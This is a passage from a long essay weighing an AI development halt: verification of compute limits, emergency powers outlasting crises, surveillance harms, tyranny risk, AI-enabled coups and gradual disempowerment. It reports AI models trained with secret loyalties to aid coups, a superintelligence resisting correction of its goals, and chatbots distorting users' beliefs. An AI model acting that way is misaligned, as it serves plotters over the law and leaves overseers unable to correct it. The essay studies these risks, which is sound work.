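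| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Catch-up with 10% of the leader's compute | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 27 months | 53 months |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 40 months | 80 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 7 months | 14 months |
| MIRI, high figure | 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

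Other researchers estimate slower rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates equivalent to a halving every six to eight months. The evidence for the faster rates is thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gets about tenfold by comparing individual models, but the comparisons range from 2 to 400 times, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

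Small projects may also gain less than large ones from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured improvement in efficiency came from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. At very small scales, efficiency might have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. But the experiments were far smaller than those a project with 1 per cent of a leading company's compute could run, so they are weak evidence of how much such a project would gain.

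The calculation also assumes that research continues at its old pace. A halt would probably slow it, since fewer people would work on AI, with fewer chips for experiments. But AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, according to Ho's study.

The same arithmetic applies to the limit on private chips. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip within two and a half years to give the same protection. If it fell tenfold a year, the limit would have to reach one chip in about 14 months. Chips also improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Eventually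 inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers, and Bostrom's argument for monitoring everyone would then apply to AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

This is the best argument for restricting research, which most people would otherwise find the most objectionable part of the plan. If the ban worked, it would protect the privacy of millions of computer owners by stopping some thousands of specialists from pursuing and publishing certain ideas. But research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was doing secret research would require surveillance much scarier than controls on chips. He expects a large coalition could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts it could do so for decades.

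Waiting to start a halt also makes it more intrusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so there are ever more chips to find. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for the models of August 2025, which did not seem able to advance AI research much. The treaty therefore controls the training of new models and leaves people fairly free to use existing ones. AI systems now increasingly help to build their successors, so a halt might also have to control how people use existing models, and inspectors or their software might then need to examine users' requests.

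### What inspectors could check without seeing everything

Some of this inspection could protect privacy. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slower cables could prevent training but still allow models to run, without anyone reading the data. Inspectors could also compare a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic with what its operator declared.

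In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise method, in which chips occasionally record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model they are training. The fingerprint does not reveal the model, but it changes if any number in the model changes. The operator later declares how it trained the model, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the training in a secure facility that both sides trust. If the resulting fingerprints match the recorded ones, the declaration was probably true. The inspectors do not need to take away a copy of the model.

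If 1 per cent of the recorded work broke the rules and inspectors reran 300 randomly chosen pieces, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But these checks cover only the chips that keep records, so they would miss undeclared data centres and research ideas worked out on a whiteboard. They also would not show whether someone was using a permitted model for forbidden research, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to verify than training.

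The chips also need protection against tampering. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop safeguards that could withstand a capable government cheating in secret, and they had seen no significant progress a year later. Until such safeguards exist, their treaty relies on inspections by officials. Anyone planning a training run of more than 10²² operations would have to show officials all the code and data, which might include medical records and trade secrets. The officials would work under supervision and could not take copies away.

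### Stopping AI and approving its return

Carlsmith distinguishes stopping development, which he calls "red-lighting", from approving the next step once it is safe enough, which he calls "green-lighting". Some plans deal only with stopping. He thinks this is a serious gap, partly because a pause is meant for safety research, much of which requires experiments on advanced AI.

Approval is fairly simple within one country. A company can show its safety case, including technical secrets, to a regulator that keeps those secrets from competitors. Because the regulator builds no AI itself, the power to approve a system stays separate from the power to use it.

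Rival states may not have a regulator they both trust. If an American company submitted its methods to an international body, the US government would have to assume that some of the staff might pass them to China, and the Chinese government would have to assume the same about a Chinese company's methods and the US. A company whose methods leaked would lose its lead. The leak would also help any secret project that had survived the halt, which would shorten the time the halt could safely last.

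The two governments could share everything, but then the leading country would give up its advantage and be worse off if the agreement collapsed. They could approve nothing, which avoids the leaks but prolongs the halt. Or one country could impose the halt on the rest and approve only its own projects, which would concentrate power dangerously. Carlsmith hopes that neutral evaluators or AI-assisted checks might offer a solution, but he does not claim to have found one. Verifying that a data centre is idle is much easier, because inspectors can do it without learning how anyone's model works.

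### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have agreed to nothing like this. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that this would not affect competition between the two countries, and three days before the meeting the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

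China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted China and the United States to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so both countries could honor it and still build superintelligence as fast as they liked.

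Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
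- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. But the four guardrails resemble Amodei's proposals for companies more than the MIRI treaty, since they don't limit compute or research. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI may already be able to replace the best human AI researchers by then.

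Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that rivals must race. In one of his examples, a country believes that building superintelligence first carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction, that letting its rival build it first carries a 60 per cent risk, and that the risk would fall to 10 per cent if neither rushed. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well be more risk than winning is worth. Each side could then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

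This works only if both governments believe the danger is real. In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. The same month he wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. A leader who thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero has little reason to stop, even with proof that the rival has already stopped.

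## How temporary controls can become permanent

Most people who want to halt AI development want it to resume one day. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. But the people who start a halt may not be the ones who decide when it ends. By then there will be an agency with inspectors, a budget and a list of forbidden research, and its staff will have their own views on whether the agency is still needed.

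### How emergency powers outlast emergencies

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of this problem in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew. In both world wars and the Depression, the public demanded action and the government took new powers. It gave up many of them afterwards but kept more power than it would have had without the crisis, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

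Higgs thought emergency powers outlast a crisis for several reasons. New agencies employ people who would lose their jobs if the powers lapsed, and some firms come to profit from the rules. Old laws also remain available to later governments. In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt used a 1917 law about trading with the enemy to close every bank in the country. Higgs thought ideology mattered most, because people who have lived through price controls or conscription find them less shocking the next time. He also argued that governments in a crisis prefer commands to taxes because commands hide the cost. The losses from a ban on AI training would be hard to see, because they could include medicines that were never developed.

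It is also hard to tell from results when a power is no longer needed. An agency can credit its own work if no attack comes and ask for more power if one does. The problem would be especially severe for an AI halt, because a world saved by the halt would look much like one that had never been in danger.

Some supporters of a pause already value precedent in the way Higgs described. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, the podcaster Liron Shapira thought the motives were bad and the execution clownish. He welcomed the order anyway in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, because it proved that the government could act. Prakash Narayanan, on the same programme, called this kind of unstructured regulation "a little bit of a small tyranny".

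The ratchet effect is weaker than it may sound. American federal spending fell from over 40 per cent of national output in 1944 to under 12 per cent in 1948, not far above the pre-war level of about 10 per cent. Governments have also grown without wars, as in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest states in the world relative to its economy. Nobody can observe how much power the American government would have had in a more peaceful century, so the size of the ratchet effect is uncertain.

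### Fear of catastrophe as a route to tyranny

Bryan Caplan, also an economist, asked in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), whether a totalitarian government could last a thousand years. Past ones have often softened when a leader died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. Their people and officials could also see that other countries were richer and freer. A totalitarian world government would leave no such countries for comparison, and new technology might solve the succession problem, for instance by keeping the leader alive.

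Caplan thought fear of catastrophe could help create such a government, since people who expect doom will accept drastic remedies. He conceded that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he argued that few problems in history were as intolerable as people believed at the time, and that some of the worst regimes arose from attempts to solve them.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He said these numbers are guesses, but they show that he considers the number of independent countries most important, since the risk is 250 times higher if only one remains than if the number does not fall. A treaty that leaves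 its members independent does not create a world government, but a council that can amend the treaty without most members' consent, and whose members are allowed to bomb countries that never joined, is a step towards one.

The investor Peter Thiel gave a religious version of this argument in interviews and lectures in 2025. He suggested that the Antichrist could take over the world by constantly talking about existential risk and promising peace and safety, and he reportedly named Yudkowsky as the sort of person he meant. The theology adds little to Caplan's argument. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, and the journalist Ross Douthat asked him whether the Antichrist might find such tools useful.

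### What surveillance has done to people

The best evidence on the lasting harm of surveillance comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 informers in 1989, more than one for every hundred people. Regional Stasi offices differed in how heavily they relied on informers, so in a 2021 study Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared counties on either side of regional borders, which should have been similar in most other ways. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

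This is good evidence that the damage can outlive the regime, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being watched. Stasi informers, who were often friends or colleagues of the people they reported on, also helped to ruin careers and put people in prison. An inspector who reads a power meter in a data centre does none of this. The parts of a halt that depend on watching researchers and encouraging colleagues to report them are closer to what the Stasi did.

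Milder surveillance may change behaviour too. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet and telephone data the American government was collecting. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, examined monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from early 2012 to the summer of 2014. Views fell by about 20 per cent after the revelations, and a rising trend turned into a falling one, although reading the articles was legal. Some of the fall may reflect fading interest in the Boston Marathon bombing, which had taken place two months earlier and probably drew extra readers for a while. If a halt required inspectors to examine what people ask existing AI models, users might become similarly wary of asking about biology or computer security.

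A surveillance power can last for years without doing much good, as one of the programmes Snowden revealed shows. After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency began collecting records of millions of Americans' telephone calls, at first on the president's authority alone and from 2006 under secret court orders. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without them.

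Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. A narrower replacement cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation before the agency dropped it in 2019. The legal authority behind both programmes lapsed in March 2020. The power ended only after more than 18 years, and a leak did more to end it than any official review.

### Powers that stayed and powers that lapsed

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and reported in 2021 that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. States of emergency probably don't cause all of this difference, since countries declare them when they are already in trouble, and leaders who want more power look for reasons to declare them. Even so, the figure is a reason to worry about who will be in office when an AI emergency comes.

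Covid restrictions were, on the whole, temporary, though many people had predicted they would never go away. Researchers at Oxford recorded government restrictions day by day in more than 180 countries until the end of 2022, and by then most of those countries had dropped compulsory stay-at-home orders. But a government can drop an order and keep the power to issue another, and countries differed much more in what they did with those powers.

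Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit and expired on schedule in March 2022, though Parliament kept a few changes, such as wider use of video links in court. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew that power in June but made it easier to declare a new health emergency, and the government declared another state of danger in the autumn. In May 2022, as the pandemic emergency was about to run out, parliament amended the constitution to allow emergencies over wars in neighbouring countries. Orbán declared one the same day, because of the war in Ukraine.

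Temporary powers can end even after people have found many new uses for them. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for rationing, conscription and wartime security, and by 1950, 39 government agencies were using the register. That December a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost his case, but the judges criticised the use of a wartime law for ordinary policing, and a new government abolished the cards in 1952. This was easy to do because nobody thought Britain would be in danger without them. People would be much more afraid to end controls on AI if they still believed the controls were preventing extinction.

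### Whether an AI halt would end

The powers could also last because the halt itself is prolonged. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could harden into a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it each time the launch date arrived, without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares this to someone who resolves to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water.

Bostrom adds that this could happen even if nobody procrastinated. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they have good reason to wait for a safer launch. By the time their wait is over, a new group may have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, this would not delay a launch for ever. If the danger fell by 10 per cent a year, any group with 60 years left to live would accept a launch once the danger reached about 13 per cent. But if research stalled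 while the danger was still 40 per cent, and people discounted the future at 3 per cent a year, those with 60 years left would refuse indefinitely, while those with 8 years left would want to launch immediately.

The wording of a ban could have the same effect. The Statement on Superintelligence, which *the perpetual technological cage* quotes, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe. A few determined scientists could prevent a consensus for decades, in good faith or not. In 1976, California similarly banned new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste permanently. Almost half a century later, that condition was still unmet and the ban was still in force. Wisconsin adopted a similar law in 1983 but repealed it in 2016, although there was still no permanent waste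 site.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a halt could become permanent without anyone enforcing it. AI has advanced quickly because investment has grown quickly, and investment depends on momentum and market mood. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would be hard to win back, and progress would depend only on the slow improvement of chips. A stall of a few years, or perhaps a decade, is plausible. But funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times. Investors would also have a better reason to return than they had then, because they have now seen what the technology can do.

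In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) calls the fear that AI development would never restart after a halt close to crazy, though she allows that she may be missing something. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people won't forget about it. She also objects that people who refuse a halt for this reason are trusting themselves over everyone who comes later.

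Some past cases support her view. In January 2012 researchers who had made bird flu more transmissible between mammals agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and the pause ended after about a year. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause in December 2017 after writing a review procedure. But the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban was still in force when Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. Few people had much to gain from supersonic flight, whereas demand for AI is enormous, so controls on AI seem more likely to be lifted, as the pauses on virus research were.

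Grace's argument is strongest for a halt in one country, where voters would see others pulling ahead. Bostrom agrees that rivalry would probably prevent endless delay, and he ranks pauses by their risk of becoming permanent. A leading company that slows down alone will speed up again when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it arose from a popular movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced treaty carries the greatest risk because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. Carlsmith doubts that even a treaty could last forever, partly because members may leave after a change of leadership. He adds that a halt meant to last longer needs more restrictive enforcement, which makes it harder to sustain and more dangerous.

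In October, a group of academics proposed a compromise, a halt of about ten years that they call a hardwired pause. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of the group, owners would gradually retire the old chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. This would require much less surveillance of people than a ban on research. It would also make the halt slow to reverse, since companies would have to replace much of their hardware before training large models again. Manufacturers could also build the new chips to run only approved models, which would give whoever approves the models considerable power over what everyone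 else may use.

### Power concentrated by restraint

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) supports serious efforts at restraint but worries most that they could concentrate power. He is fairly relaxed about national regulators, since they don't build the systems they approve. He is more concerned about plans that merge all advanced AI work into a single project, or that rely on one country becoming strong enough to impose restraint on the others.

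In 2024, Amodei described a strategy of the second kind, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Carlsmith points out that such a coalition could also enforce limits on dangerous AI development. But it would first have to build very powerful AI itself, and it would then have both the strongest systems and the right to forbid everyone else's. Citizens of the member countries could vote their governments out, but everyone else would depend on the coalition's goodwill.

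If democracies restrain AI development while authoritarian countries don't, power could concentrate in worse hands. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this possibility. But restraint could also spread power, because unrestrained development might leave one company or government in control of superintelligence. A delay would also give legislatures and courts time to prepare. A government that doubted AI would ever escape human control might still join a halt to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. Whether a halt concentrates power depends on who enforces it and whether the enforcers may keep building AI themselves.

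### The price of a year's delay with tyranny included

Carlsmith's break-even calculation for civilisation can include the risk of tyranny. With the background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and the invented 0.5 per cent yearly chance of tyranny used earlier, and if tyranny is as bad as extinction, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than 0.6 percentage points. If tyranny is half as bad, the threshold is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 percentage points.

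Even Caplan's guess for a world with a single government, 25 per cent over a thousand years, averages only about 0.03 per cent a year. That is far below 0.5 per cent, though the risk could be much higher than average in the first few decades. The last column of the table gives the best delay under the earlier formula, assuming the danger from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

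| Yearly chance of tyranny from enforcement | Badness compared with extinction | AI danger must fall each year by more than | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1 points | 38 years |
| 0.03% (Caplan, one world government) | Equal | 0.13 points | 35 years |
| 0.5% | Half | 0.35 points | 26 years |
| 0.5% | Equal | 0.6 points | 21 years |
| 2% | Equal | 2.1 points | 10 years |

In the first year of such a halt, the danger from AI would fall by five percentage points, which is more than enough to justify it in every row. The fear of tyranny is therefore a weak argument against a short halt, unless safety research goes very badly, but a strong one against a halt lasting decades. The difference would be greater if the danger of tyranny grew as officials became used to their powers. If that danger started at 0.1 per cent a year and rose by 0.1 points annually, it would reach 1 per cent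 in the tenth year, and the danger from AI would have to fall by more than 1.1 points that year to justify continuing.

This assumes that the danger of tyranny ends when the halt does, which Higgs would question. If the inspectors and their powers stayed in place for 20 years after a one-year halt, at the same 0.5 per cent a year, the total chance of tyranny would be about 10 per cent. Most of that risk would come from setting up the controls at all, so shortening the halt would reduce it very little.

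### Expiry dates, courts and divided powers

Carlsmith suggests designing international controls with expiry dates, transparency rules and oversight by several independent bodies. Governments have tried all of these in other fields, with mixed results.

An expiry date forces legislators to debate a temporary power, but they often make it permanent. In 2001 Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The provision that the government used to collect telephone records was one of the other two, and it eventually lapsed. Expiry dates are even less effective when the official who holds the power can renew it alone. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than 45 times.

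The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each renewal should need a larger majority, rising from a bare majority of the legislature to 60, 70 and then 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule, requiring 60 per cent for later extensions of a state of emergency. When Covid arrived, the government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it month by month, and kept it going for two years. A safeguard in one law is of limited use if a government can use the same power under another law that lacks the safeguard, as with the export controls used against Anthropic in June.

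Courts depend on somebody being able to bring a case. The secret court that approved the collection of American telephone records heard only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it approved more than 33,900 surveillance requests and rejected 11, though it had the government change some of them first. After Snowden made the programme public, its opponents could sue, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. In Israel, where people knew that the security service was tracking the phones of Covid patients, the Supreme Court restricted the practice within a year. These cases are a reason to publish the rules of an AI halt and the number of inspections, even if the technical findings have to stay secret.

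If Caplan is right, dividing power among countries would probably help most, but it would also make the halt easier to break. Expiry dates involve a similar trade-off. When a government's emergency powers lapse, the country usually returns to a condition it has survived before. If an AI halt lapsed because its supporters won only 79 per cent of the votes, companies could resume work that most legislators still thought might kill everyone. If the halt instead continued until a large majority voted to end it, that danger would be removed, but a minority could keep the halt and its inspectors in place for ever.

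## How unrestrained AI can reduce freedom

When controls on AI lapse, companies regain the freedom to build what they like, but other people don't necessarily become freer. Repealing a rule adds some liberty on Berlin's account, but on Pettit's, people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. A company or government could gain such power without any new law. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes liberal democracy as a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy. It argues that AI will change how easy it is to monitor and coordinate people so much that today's institutions will no longer fit. A country could then slide into despotism or anarchy without anyone choosing it.

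### Coups that need few people

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to obey. In March 1920 the politician Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops occupied Berlin. Civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, millions of workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within a week. A coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed in three days, partly because a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

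Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. Plotters would no longer have to recruit thousands of people, any of whom might talk or change sides. AI systems could plan the coup, hack computers and watch opponents, and eventually fly drones and run ministries. The plotters would need only the systems' obedience, which they could get in several ways. A head of state could commission military AI that obeys the leader instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves until nobody could resist them. After the coup, a revolt would be much harder because machines would have replaced the soldiers who might have joined it.

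This assumes that AI can replace most of the security forces, including their physical work, that it reliably obeys the plotters, and that nobody else has comparable AI. Some evidence supports parts of this assumption. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, though it adds that authoritarian practices do not originate with AI. A modern equivalent of the Stasi, which needed 189,000 informers, might need very few.

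AI models can refuse orders too. *PowerBench* (2026) tests whether they will help people gain power over others. In one sample request, the head of a national records commission wants to replace a citizens' assembly as the final authority on disputed facts. Of 24 models, 18 refused to help. That is encouraging, but an official with this plan needs only one that will help, and anyone who controls a model's training can probably train it not to refuse.

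Companies that supply AI to a government can also refuse its demands. Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to an interview in Persuasion with Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser. Platformer reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum. Amodei says the company held out against autonomous weapons even under threat of legal sanctions, which is roughly what the Berlin civil servants had done. But a government can turn to another supplier, and a company strong enough to defy an army would itself be dangerous.

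Critics can reply that military superiority doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had overwhelming force in Vietnam and Afghanistan but couldn't establish a stable government in either country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself prove permanent disempowerment, because one must also explain why every means of correcting it fails. These are good reasons to doubt that a coup would last while its leaders still needed people to guard buildings and repair machines. Afghanistan is weaker evidence about a fully automated state, though. The American-backed government fell in 2021 largely because its own soldiers stopped fighting, and a fully automated state wouldn't depend on soldiers.

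### Dickens on superintelligence and liberal democracy

The blogger Michael Dickens argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026) that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default end liberal democracy, even if nobody planned a coup and the ASI did exactly what its owners wanted. He reasons that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, whereas whoever controlled an ASI could defeat everyone else combined.

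In Dickens's example, the American military's research agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project decides to keep it. If the president sends the army, the system defeats it, and Congress has even less power to intervene. Civil liberties would then survive only as long as the system's controllers allowed them, like the liberties of Pettit's slave with a kind master.

A superintelligence might protect democracy by refusing unlawful orders. But to be reliable it would have to resist attempts to change that goal, so its makers could not correct a mistake in it. Dickens also considers spreading AI so widely that nobody gets far ahead. Everyone first receives a personal assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers then give everyone a series of improvements, each too small for the new version to defeat all the old ones together. A developer who kept a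 new version to themselves would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, and would lose that conflict.

Spreading AI gradually might require very small steps. Suppose an AI's strength in a conflict equals its quality multiplied by the computing power it runs on. If the leading developer owned 40 per cent of the world's computing power, each new version would have to be less than 1.5 times as good as the last. If it owned 10 per cent, the limit would be nine times. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working and would rather pause development. The plan would still need many of the same controls as a halt, including a binding treaty, chip monitoring and probably a way to shut down a rogue developer's data centres.

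Giving everyone a personal superintelligent AI could also go wrong after succeeding. If attack is easier than defence, a few people could use their AI to cause a catastrophe. Many superintelligences with different goals might fight wars, or threaten torture to get their way and then carry it out. Liberalism also protects only those who can assert their rights. Dickens points out that factory-farmed chickens won't have superintelligent assistants, and digital minds, if they can suffer, might be equally unprotected.

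The argument depends on one group getting so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt this in *Liberalism Forever*, noting that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance. They see no obvious path to such dominance if advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies. At present, several companies in rival countries are within months of one another, which supports their view. But if recursive self-improvement were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be decisive, and history is a poor guide to whether that could happen.

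### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control of their society without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes from being needed. By 2025, workers' pay in the United States had stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumer spending was about 70 per cent.

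In this scenario, AI becomes a better substitute for most human work, including the complex jobs that people moved into after earlier waves of automation. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to firms that don't. Minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules speed up the change because they make people more expensive to employ but don't apply to AI. Fewer people train for jobs they expect to disappear. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

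Governments also come to need people less. States extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled taxpayers and willing soldiers. A state that taxes AI profits and uses automated police needs neither. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

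An obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay everyone an income. How much it would have to pay depends on whether the aim is to protect people's standard of living or their influence. Suppose output triples while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent. A transfer of 10 per cent of the new output would leave total income from wages and transfers unchanged, but people would need a transfer of 50 per cent to keep their 60 per cent share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of that share relative disempowerment, and it could happen even while everyone got richer. The payments would also make people dependent on the government, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state.

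The scenario assumes that AI will outperform people at almost everything, that those who hold back will lose to competitors, and that voters won't organise in time. Goldstein and Salib mainly dispute the last assumption. They argue that if most people lost their jobs, most voters would demand redistribution rather than starve. With that money, people would remain the economy's main customers, so businesses would still produce what they wanted. Human wages might not collapse either, since people could still earn well at tasks for which no AI capacity was left, provided AI did not outbid them for energy and land.

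They also think the comparison with rentier states is wrong. In the theory that Kulveit and colleagues rely on, a rentier state gets its income from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it. A state that taxed AI at home would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. If one company owned all the AI, a democratic government could seize it and share the proceeds. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth.

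This is a strong reply as long as elections still decide who governs. But a government that seized the AI company would own the source of its income, as the Gulf monarchies do, so seizing it would bring back the danger. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its people's labor.

In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, elites accept democracy because they fear revolution, and lasting voting rights are a more credible promise than a temporary handout. Goldstein and Salib also discuss the concern that AI could make revolution impossible, which would remove this reason to share power. They respond that new weapons might make citizens more dangerous to the state, and that AI agents with goals of their own might want redistribution too. The first possibility is hardly reassuring, since the same spread of cheap weapons led Bostrom to consider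 making everyone wear a camera around their neck.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protest movements and political conflict. The growing public backlash against AI in 2026 gives this objection some support. Kulveit and colleagues did anticipate resistance, but they expect companies to use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Nobody has yet observed a whole society going through this process, and both sides rely on analogies.

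### Handing decisions to AI

People may also give up control because AI decides better or faster than they do. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how a program's recommendation in a government office becomes the default and then the rule. Officials there seldom override it, partly because their employer discourages exceptions and partly because they have forgotten how to decide for themselves.

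Even very simple software can reduce people's freedom. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income to estimate whether they had received too much welfare, then demanded money back. It wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people before the government conceded in 2019 that the method was unlawful. Courts and publicity eventually stopped it, but that took years, even though anyone could have understood the arithmetic. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* warns that AI without legal safeguards makes power illegible to the public. Decisions that people cannot understand would be even harder to challenge than Robodebt's.

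The best measurements concern private life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

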